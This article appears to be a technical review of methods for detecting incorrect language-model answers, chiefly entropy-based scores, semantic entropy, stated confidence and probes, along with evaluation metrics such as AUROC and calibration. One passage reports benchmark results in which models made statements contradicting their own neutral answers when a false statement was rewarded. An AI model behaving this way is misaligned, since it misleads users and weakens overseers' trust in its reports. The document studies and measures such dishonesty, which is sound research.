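# Detecting incorrect outputs of language models with entropy, stated confidence and probes

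## What a detector of incorrect outputs does and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Nothing in any single reply shows that the model was guessing, but the disagreement among the three does.

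A detector of incorrect outputs looks for signs that a model's answer is wrong. A system with a detector can decline to answer, warn its user, or pass the question on to a search engine or a person. Some detectors check answers against documents, but the right document is often missing, and much research studies detection using the model alone. Some of these methods measure how uncertain the model is, over its next word or over the meanings of repeated answers. Others ask the model how confident it is, or train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activations while it answers.

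### The task

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors and 17 datasets, defines the task broadly enough to cover all of these. Given a question Q and a model's answer A, a function G should return 0 if A agrees in meaning with the accepted answer and 1 if it does not. Actual detectors return a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an answer is flagged as incorrect. To test a detector, researchers collect answers, label each one correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference, and measure how well the detector's numbers match the labels. Li and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the answers, so its mistakes affect every score.

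Most researchers write "hallucination" where "incorrect output" would do, and the word's meaning has drifted. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The meaning of "confabulation" is even less settled. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for a wrong answer that changes with the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C (right) and sometimes KRAS G12D (wrong). Kim and colleagues use the word only for errors that rewording or resampling never corrects, so the sotorasib error would not count.

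### What a detector can read

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, the software draws one token from that distribution, and the step repeats. The product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens is the sequence probability of the answer:

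$$P(\text{answer}\mid x)=P(y_1\mid x)\cdot P(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots P(y_T\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{T-1})$$

Here x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a sequence probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Longer answers get smaller products whatever their quality, so many researchers take the T-th root, which is about 0.71 in this example.

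Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it draws from the model's probabilities unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues generate one answer at temperature 0.1, treat it as the model's best attempt, and grade it. They also generate ten answers at temperature 1 to see how much they vary.

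Each token passes through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model common in this research). Each layer computes a hidden state for the token, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. The final hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, and the earlier ones hold intermediate results. A linear probe takes one hidden state and computes a weighted sum of its entries as the score.

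Not every user can see a model's token probabilities and hidden states. Li and colleagues call detectors black-box if they use only text, gray-box if they also use token probabilities, and white-box if they use hidden states. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) call any method that uses more than text white-box, so it is worth checking whether a white-box method needs hidden states or only token probabilities.

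| Signal | Access | Extra work per answer | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, entropy over tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none | Not needed |
| Agreement or entropy over sampled answers | Text; some versions use token probabilities | Several more answers, often five to ten | Not needed |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few more tokens, or one more question | Not needed |
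| P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true | Token probabilities | One more question | Optional, as examples in the prompt |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Needed for training |

Researchers could only run experiments that their access to a model allowed. When Farquhar and colleagues ran their study, OpenAI released neither probabilities nor hidden states for GPT-4, so the researchers had to use a version of their method that only counts how many sampled answers share a meaning.

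### Where incorrect answers come from

Some errors arise because the model never learned the fact. Birthdays are the standard case: no pattern connects a name with a date, so a date that the training text omits leaves the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. They use the model itself as a classifier of statements, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. Then

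$$\mathrm{err}\;\geq\;2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the rate at which that classifier goes wrong on an even mix of true statements and random false ones, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a calibration gap that ordinary pretraining keeps small. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the middle term hardly matters. Where the model's own probabilities fail to separate true from false, in other words, the model must also generate falsehoods. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

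When a model answers wrongly, a fact it never stored looks much like one it fails to recall. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the prompt. Between 4% and 24% of the new answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but named the arctic fox when instructed to be factual and precise. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored 95–98% of its test facts. It attributes many of the remaining errors to failed recall, especially for rare facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction. A fair share of the errors that look like ignorance in strong models are therefore probably failures of recall.

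A learned misconception is different because the model has learned something false. Training text contains myths and mistakes, and a model that fits the text well reproduces them. The model usually gives the same answer when asked again.

Language models can also make reasoning errors when they aren't missing any facts about the world. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and has to work out the letters from them. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and correctly counts one D.

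Finally, a model can state something that it represents as false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models in situations that rewarded a false statement about some fact, such as drafting material for someone with an interest in the matter, and then asked about the same fact neutrally several times. Grok 2 contradicted its neutral answer in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. The researchers inferred what a model represents from the consistency of its answers, whereas a probe would estimate it from the hidden states.

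Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, observes that misconceptions, lies and failures of reasoning can all produce the same answer in every sample, with high token probabilities. Such an error is called a confident error. When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its answers more often vary, as with the three birthdays. These are only tendencies. The letter counts varied between two and three, and Chauhan also found models that confidently repeated the same made-up answer to questions that have no answer.

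### Uncertain, incorrect, dishonest

A model is uncertain when its probabilities are spread out, incorrect when its answer doesn't match the facts, and dishonest when its answer doesn't match what it takes to be true. Each can occur without the others. A model asked repeatedly for a prime number below 20 will give different answers without any of them being wrong. A model that repeats a misconception is wrong, but it may be neither uncertain nor dishonest.

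Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it, and inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the truth. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). *HACK* (2025) uses a looser definition, under which any answer that differs from the model's internal knowledge is dishonest. This seems too broad, since it would count the arctic fox answer as dishonest even though nothing in the prompt gave the model a reason to mislead anyone.

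A detector of uncertainty catches an error only when the model is uncertain about its answer. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged confidently wrong answers less often than hedged ones ("I am not sure, but maybe"), which a reader can spot without help.

### Scoring the ranking

The most common score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

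AUROC needs a yes-or-no label for each answer. A summary or a translation is good to a degree, and Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers have set the cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" arbitrarily, so that their results do not compare. They prefer the prediction-rejection ratio, PRR. Discard the least certain outputs one after another, record the average quality of what remains, and measure the area under the resulting curve. Then

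$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unc}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}$$

where "unc" stands for the detector under test, "rnd" for discarding at random, and "oracle" for discarding the worst outputs first. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle and 0 is chance. Negative values mean that the detector throws away better outputs than chance would, and Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, report a good many of them.

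### Scoring the probabilities

AUROC and PRR measure discrimination, how well a score separates correct from incorrect outputs. Calibration is a separate matter. A detector is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70%, 70% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, ECE. It sorts the N answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each:

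$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between each confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts. Group the answers by the confidence they received, so that group k has n_k answers, confidence p_k and accuracy ȳ_k, and let ȳ be the accuracy overall:

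$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability, despite its name, measures error, so lower values are better. Resolution increases as the detector better separates correct answers from incorrect ones, which makes the groups differ more in accuracy, so it should be high. The uncertainty term depends on the questions and the model, and no detector can change it.

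Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are correct. A constant detector assigns every answer a 0.7 probability of being correct. An overconfident detector assigns 0.95 to every correct answer and 0.85 to every incorrect one.

| Detector | ECE (10 bins) | AUROC | PRR | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
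| Overconfident | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | 0.2185 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.2185 |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

The constant detector is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the 30 errors, a problem that *CALIBER* (2026) also warns about. The overconfident detector finds all 30, yet it has a worse ECE and a slightly worse Brier score. Its ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, both of its confidence values fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1, where mean confidence is 0.92 and accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE drops to 0.22.

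Recalibration replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level on held-back labelled answers. For the overconfident detector, 0.95 becomes 1 and 0.85 becomes 0, so its calibration error falls to zero. The constant detector gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, which already matches its accuracy, so recalibration doesn't change it. The choice of method matters a little with messier data. Vashurin and colleagues note that averaging within bins can reorder the answers, whereas isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, keeps their order. With either method, the held-back answers have to resemble the ones the detector will score later.

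Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether scores are meaningful as probabilities. They also checked the technical reports of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the values of stated confidence and agreement among samples shouldn't be taken literally. The case for AUROC is stronger when the goal is only to find wrong answers, because labelled answers can be used to correct the scale of the scores but not a poor ranking. Calibration matters when someone has to act on the number itself, for example by sending every answer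 with more than a 10% chance of error to a person.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of detectors. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten samples on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that answered 28% of them correctly. The probe was trained to predict disagreement among samples, so it is an indirect test of probing. By ECE, stated confidence did best (0.033), followed by the probe (0.034) and agreement (0.068). By Brier score, agreement did best (0.147), followed by the probe (0.152) and stated confidence (0.171), because agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence. Even after recalibration, stated confidence stayed below 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, remaining close to the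 average much as the constant detector does.

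## Entropy over tokens and entropy over meanings

The simplest detectors compute a score from the token probabilities the model already produces, since a model that is guessing usually spreads its probability over several candidates. However, these scores also depend on things that have little to do with the facts, chiefly wording and answer length. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy to remove the effect of wording.

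### Scores from token probabilities

The sequence probability of an answer is a product, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is a sum:

$$\log P(s\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(s_t\mid s_{<t},x)$$

Here x is the question, s is an answer of T tokens, and s_{<t} denotes the tokens before the t-th. The negative of the sum measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the model was certain to give the answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely.

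Perplexity averages this quantity over the tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(s_t\mid s_{<t},x)\Bigr)$$

Perplexity is 1 divided by the T-th root of the sequence probability, where T is the number of tokens. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is about 1.41, as if the model had chosen among 1.41 equally likely tokens at each step.

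Perplexity depends only on the tokens that the software picked. Entropy also takes the alternatives into account. The entropy of a distribution is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Mean token entropy computes H over the whole vocabulary V at each step and averages the results:

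$$\mathrm{MTE}(s)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}P(v\mid s_{<t},x)\log P(v\mid s_{<t},x)$$

Suppose that at each step of the three-token answer, a single alternative token takes all the remaining probability. The three entropies are then 0.33, 0.50 and 0.69 nats, and their mean is 0.51. If fifty tokens instead shared the remaining half of the probability equally at the last step, the entropy of that step would rise to 2.65 nats, but the perplexity of the answer would stay at 1.41.

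Perplexity and mean token entropy describe one answer. Predictive entropy describes the whole range of answers that the model might give to a question:

$$\mathrm{PE}(x)=-\sum_{s}P(s\mid x)\log P(s\mid x)\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P(s^{(m)}\mid x)$$

The exact sum runs over every possible string, so nobody can compute it. But entropy is the average of −log P over answers drawn from the model, and M sampled answers therefore give an estimate. The estimate is noisy, because improbable answers have very large values of −log P and a few of them can dominate the average. Length-normalised entropy divides each term by the number of tokens in that answer:

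$$\mathrm{LNE}(x)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T_m}\log P(s^{(m)}\mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues use an entropy of this length-normalised kind as a baseline and call it naive entropy.

### Wording and length

Kuhn and colleagues use a small example to show how differences in wording can inflate entropy. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the total probability of answers that mean Paris has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. The entropy over meanings drops to 0.33.

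The two entropies differ by an exact amount. If every string belongs to one meaning c, then

$$H(\text{strings})=H(\text{meanings})+\sum_c P(c)\,H(\text{strings within }c)$$

In the second case this is 0.943 = 0.325 + 0.618. Only the entropy over meanings is relevant to whether the answer is right. The other term measures how much the wording varies when the meaning is the same, and it can be large even for a fact the model knows well.

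The gap in probability between a model's two most likely answers is a poor indicator of whether its answer is correct. Kuhn and colleagues tested this score on a 13-billion-parameter model and got an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. The second answer was sometimes a paraphrase of the first ("Thomas Edison" and "Edison") and sometimes a rival answer, and the gap was often similar in both cases.

Length causes a different error, because longer answers have lower sequence probabilities even when each token is just as probable. Dividing by length corrects this but, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, assumes that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. Where wrong answers do tend to be longer, the correction discards that information.

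Averaging over tokens can also hide uncertainty about a fact. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the name of a city, with a probability of 0.5. Its perplexity is 1.08, which suggests near certainty. If the model gives only the city's name, with the same probability, the perplexity is 2. The model is equally unsure of the fact in both cases, but the nine unimportant tokens lower the sentence's perplexity.

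The effect of normalisation depends on the data. Kuhn and colleagues found that it made a large difference on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage, where the reference answers vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers are a word or a short phrase. Farquhar and colleagues also normalise, though they concede that it has little theoretical justification.

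### The semantic entropy algorithm

Semantic entropy estimates the entropy over meanings directly. It takes four steps.

1. **Sample.** Draw M answers to the question from the model and record their token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues restricted the choice of each token to the fifty most likely ones and, among those, to the likeliest that together hold 90% of the probability.
2. **Group.** Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A second model makes this judgement. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a network of 1.5 billion parameters that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
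3. **Sum.** Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then divide by the total so that the groups' shares sum to 1.
4. **Take the entropy** of those shares.

In symbols, with C₁ to C_k for the groups:

$$P(C_i\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_i}P(s\mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s\in C_j}P(s\mid x)},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(C_i\mid x)\log P(C_i\mid x)$$

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, because a vague answer can follow from many specific ones. "A European city" follows from both "Paris" and "Rome", so a one-way test could group these conflicting answers together. The software also puts the question before each answer when comparing them, since "Paris" alone is not a complete claim.

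Farquhar and colleagues added the division in the third step in the 2024 version because length-normalised probabilities can sum to more than 1. They also changed the last step. The 2023 formula takes the plain average of −log P over the groups, so a group with one answer counts as much as a group with nine. For the example with 90% on Paris and 10% on London, it gives 1.20 nats, compared with 0.33 under the 2024 formula.

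Farquhar and colleagues call the counting version that they used for GPT-4 discrete semantic entropy. Each group's share is the fraction of the samples that fall into it. They found that this version did about as well as the full one. The two converge as the number of samples grows. The discrete score depends only on the sizes of the groups, so with ten samples it can take at most 42 values, between 0 and 2.30 nats, and many questions tie.

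Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia and gets these answers:

| Answer | Times | Share among strings | Share among meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 (with "It's Canberra") |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | 0.2 | (counted above) |
| "Sydney" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Over strings, the entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.2\ln 0.2+0.3\ln 0.3)=0.347+0.322+0.361=1.03\text{ nats}$$

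and over meanings it is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3)=0.250+0.361=0.61\text{ nats}$$

The missing 0.42 nats came from the choice between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". If the model answers "Sydney" all ten times, the answers form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten answers of "Canberra" also give 0, so the method can't detect that "Sydney" is wrong.

Semantic entropy is a score for the question rather than for any one answer, so the ten answers in the table give 0.61 nats whether the user was shown "Canberra" or "Sydney". A related measure, semantic agreement, is the share of samples that mean the same as the answer given, which is 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney". Semantic entropy has to be recalibrated before it can be read as a probability of error.

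A high score doesn't always point to an error either, as the example of the primes below 20 shows. Statisticians separate aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data (several answers are possible), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Kuhn and colleagues did not address epistemic uncertainty because it is hard to estimate for very large models. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It also changes the sampling to produce answers that differ more in meaning, and reports better detection on several question-answering tasks. People who read semantic entropy as a sign of missing knowledge assume that the question has one right answer, which is true of most test questions but not of many questions that users ask.

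### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on OPT, a family of openly available models from 2022, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They took about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA and sampled ten answers per question. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. Human graders agreed with those labels on 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers.

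For the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, slightly above the 0.80 and 0.75 of length-normalised entropy. The advantage grew with model size and with the number of samples, since more samples bring more paraphrases, which a string-based score counts as disagreement.

The method works because the model's samples tend to differ more in meaning when its answer is wrong. On TriviaQA, the ten samples for a question contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model answered wrongly and 1.89 when it answered correctly. On CoQA the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. The number of meanings alone, without their probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

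In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues moved to chat models and full-sentence answers, which averaged about 96 characters. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and school arithmetic. They withheld the passages that accompany some of these datasets because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer.

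Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for a linear probe on the model's final hidden state. Semantic entropy kept its AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

One of their examples shows the kind of error entropy over meanings catches. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B answered that it inhibits the mTOR pathway. In other samples, the model said that the protein shapes the cell's skeleton, regulates chromosome recombination, or controls lipid metabolism. STARD10 is in fact a lipid transfer protein. Each answer is fluent and specific, so the guessing is visible only when the answers are compared.

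Farquhar and colleagues also infer from their results that varying answers make up a principal part of all errors. They reason that a probe can in principle learn to detect any kind of error, whereas semantic entropy detects only answers that vary, yet semantic entropy performed better. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the probe may have done worse only because it was a poor one. It used only the final hidden state, and the study set aside 400 training questions per dataset. The models are also from 2023 or earlier, and stronger models could well make a different mix of errors.

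### Errors in grouping

Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each dataset by hand and found that the entailment model correctly judged whether two answers meant the same thing in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, its accuracy fell to 61%. The sampled answers at that temperature were jumbles of words from the passage, with no clear meaning to compare. On CoQA, length-normalised entropy outperformed semantic entropy at high temperatures.

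Other mistakes come from how the method decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1 October 1998" and another gave "1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely error. Naive entropy, which ignores meaning, classified this answer correctly. Separating the two would have been appropriate if the question had asked for the day of the launch. How finely to divide meanings therefore depends on what the person asking wants to know, and the entailment test has only the wording of the question to indicate that.

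For short claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would have merged the two dates, but it would also merge "a European city" with "Paris", so it reduces wrong splits but adds wrong merges. For full sentences they kept the strict rule but replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

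The entailment model's mistakes can also make the groups inconsistent. Sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. An imperfect classifier can accept the first two matches and reject the third, and then the groups depend on the order in which the software processes the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no noticeable harm in their data, where most cases were clear-cut. Short factual answers are easier to group than long ones, though. If two paragraphs agree on four points and differ on a fifth, it isn't clear whether they belong in the same group.

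### Samples and cost

Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty samples per question with three OPT models on CoQA and found no significant gain beyond ten. Many later tests have used fewer. Li and colleagues, for example, drew five.

A small sample can miss a minority answer. If a model would give a different answer one time in ten, the probability that all samples agree is 0.59 for five samples, 0.35 for ten and 0.12 for twenty. A model can therefore be fairly uncertain even when five samples give a semantic entropy of 0. This matters less for AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank answers overall, than for someone who wants to show any answer with a score of 0.

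Raising the sampling temperature makes the samples more varied and so more likely to include a rival answer, but it also makes them worse. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5 on both of their datasets. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. The difference probably comes from the models. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, which was not trained as a chat assistant, and chat models tend to stay coherent at temperatures where OPT did not.

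A variant of beam search, which concentrates on the most probable answers, produced about half as much variety as ordinary sampling and had a lower AUROC (0.735 against 0.758).

Generating the answers takes the most computation, because the model must write ten samples in addition to the answer being graded. Grouping the samples by meaning takes less. Ten samples form 45 pairs, each of which needs a test in both directions, but comparing each sample only with the first member of each group reduces this to at most 17 pairs when there are two groups. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that DeBERTa compares a pair faster than their largest model writes a single token. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, which takes more computation.

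Drawing extra samples doesn't always improve the ranking. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, drew ten samples from each of six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and pooled eight question sets, some with passages and some without. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the model. Mean token entropy, which needs only a single answer, did slightly better on three of the six models. Semantic entropy had its largest lead on Gemma-2-9B, with 0.75 against 0.70. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, perplexity beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four main models, and methods that generate repeatedly consistently needed more computation.

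### The first token of the answer

If a model is torn between Canberra and Sydney, its probabilities are already split before it writes the first word. Sampling ten answers is a slow way of measuring that split. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, a workshop paper of 2026, measure it directly. They let the model write one answer, always taking the most likely token, and find the first token that belongs to the answer proper, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They then take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

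$$\varphi_{\text{first}}=1-\frac{H}{\log 100}$$

where H is the entropy of the 100 probabilities. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. A split of 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney" gives 0.87.

Gabriel and Wang tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA. The models answered 59% of the TriviaQA questions and 24% of the PopQA questions correctly. The first-token score was compared with semantic agreement among ten samples, not with semantic entropy itself. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the first-token score had an AUROC of 0.820 and semantic agreement had 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six, so Gabriel and Wang claim that their score matches semantic agreement, not that it is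 better in general. Their score needs one generation, while semantic agreement needs eleven, plus the computation for grouping.

The two scores largely measure the same thing. Their average correlation was 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over the first token alone. Gabriel and Wang also checked whether the score just reflected answer length. Longer answers had slightly lower scores. On PopQA, most of this association disappeared once they accounted for wrong answers being longer, but on TriviaQA a weak association remained for Llama and Mistral.

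Their experiment contains another comparison that bears on semantic entropy. Agreement between exact strings, with no grouping by meaning, had an AUROC of 0.791, almost the same as semantic agreement. Set beside the founding experiments, this suggests that grouping pays only when the model has room to rephrase:

| Study | Answers | Score without grouping | Score with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and Wang, six combinations | Short | 0.791 (string agreement) | 0.793 (semantic agreement) |
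| Kuhn and colleagues, CoQA | Short to medium | 0.75 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.77 (semantic entropy) |
| Kuhn and colleagues, TriviaQA | Short | 0.80 (length-normalised entropy) | 0.83 (semantic entropy) |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 30 combinations | Full sentences | 0.691 (naive entropy) | 0.790 (semantic entropy) |

The rows differ in models, datasets and scores as well as in length, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

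The first-token score has the same weakness as other token-level scores, in a milder form. If a fifth of the probability goes to "It's Canberra", some of it sits on the token "It", and the score drops from 0.87 to 0.78 because of a difference in wording. This should be much worse for sentence-length answers, which can open in many ways. The score can also miss real uncertainty. If a model splits its probability between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D as the target of sotorasib, both answers start with the same token and the uncertainty appears only at the end. Gabriel and Wang limit their claim to short factual answers from models of this size, and they didn't compare their score with sequence probability, which takes just as little compute. Even so, the first-token score is a strong baseline for new sampling methods for short answers.

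### Errors that repeat

Like every other score based on the spread of a model's probability, semantic entropy misses confident errors. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover systematic failures of reasoning or errors learned from bad training data, and Kuhn and colleagues say theirs does not protect against a model that deceives.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, tests this weakness. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran semantic entropy on it with five samples at a temperature of 0.7. The average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones. Both values are close to zero, so the models mostly gave the same answer each time, whether it was right or wrong. The AUROC was 0.58, against 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. In a separate comparison on four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy had an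 AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60, and plain token entropy had 0.51 to 0.52, barely above chance.

The 0.58 for semantic entropy isn't directly comparable with the probes' figures. Cho and colleagues gave the probes correct and incorrect answers that come with the dataset, after training them on other questions from the same dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training and uses answers sampled from the model. The figures therefore don't show how well a probe would do on the model's own answers. The low score for semantic entropy is still informative, although more samples at a higher temperature might have raised it a little. The failure also seems specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True), another score based on the model's output, did about as well as the internal signal, though Cho and colleagues didn't report semantic entropy for those sets.

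Models also make confident errors when the problem lies in the text they have to work from. Hajji and colleagues separate extrinsic hallucinations, in which the model lacks the knowledge it needs, from intrinsic ones, in which its answer contradicts or goes beyond the passage it was given. They tested the extrinsic kind with questions drawn from Wikipedia and questions about things that don't exist. Semantic entropy was the best method they tested on these, as one would expect if a model that doesn't know the answer makes up a new one each time.

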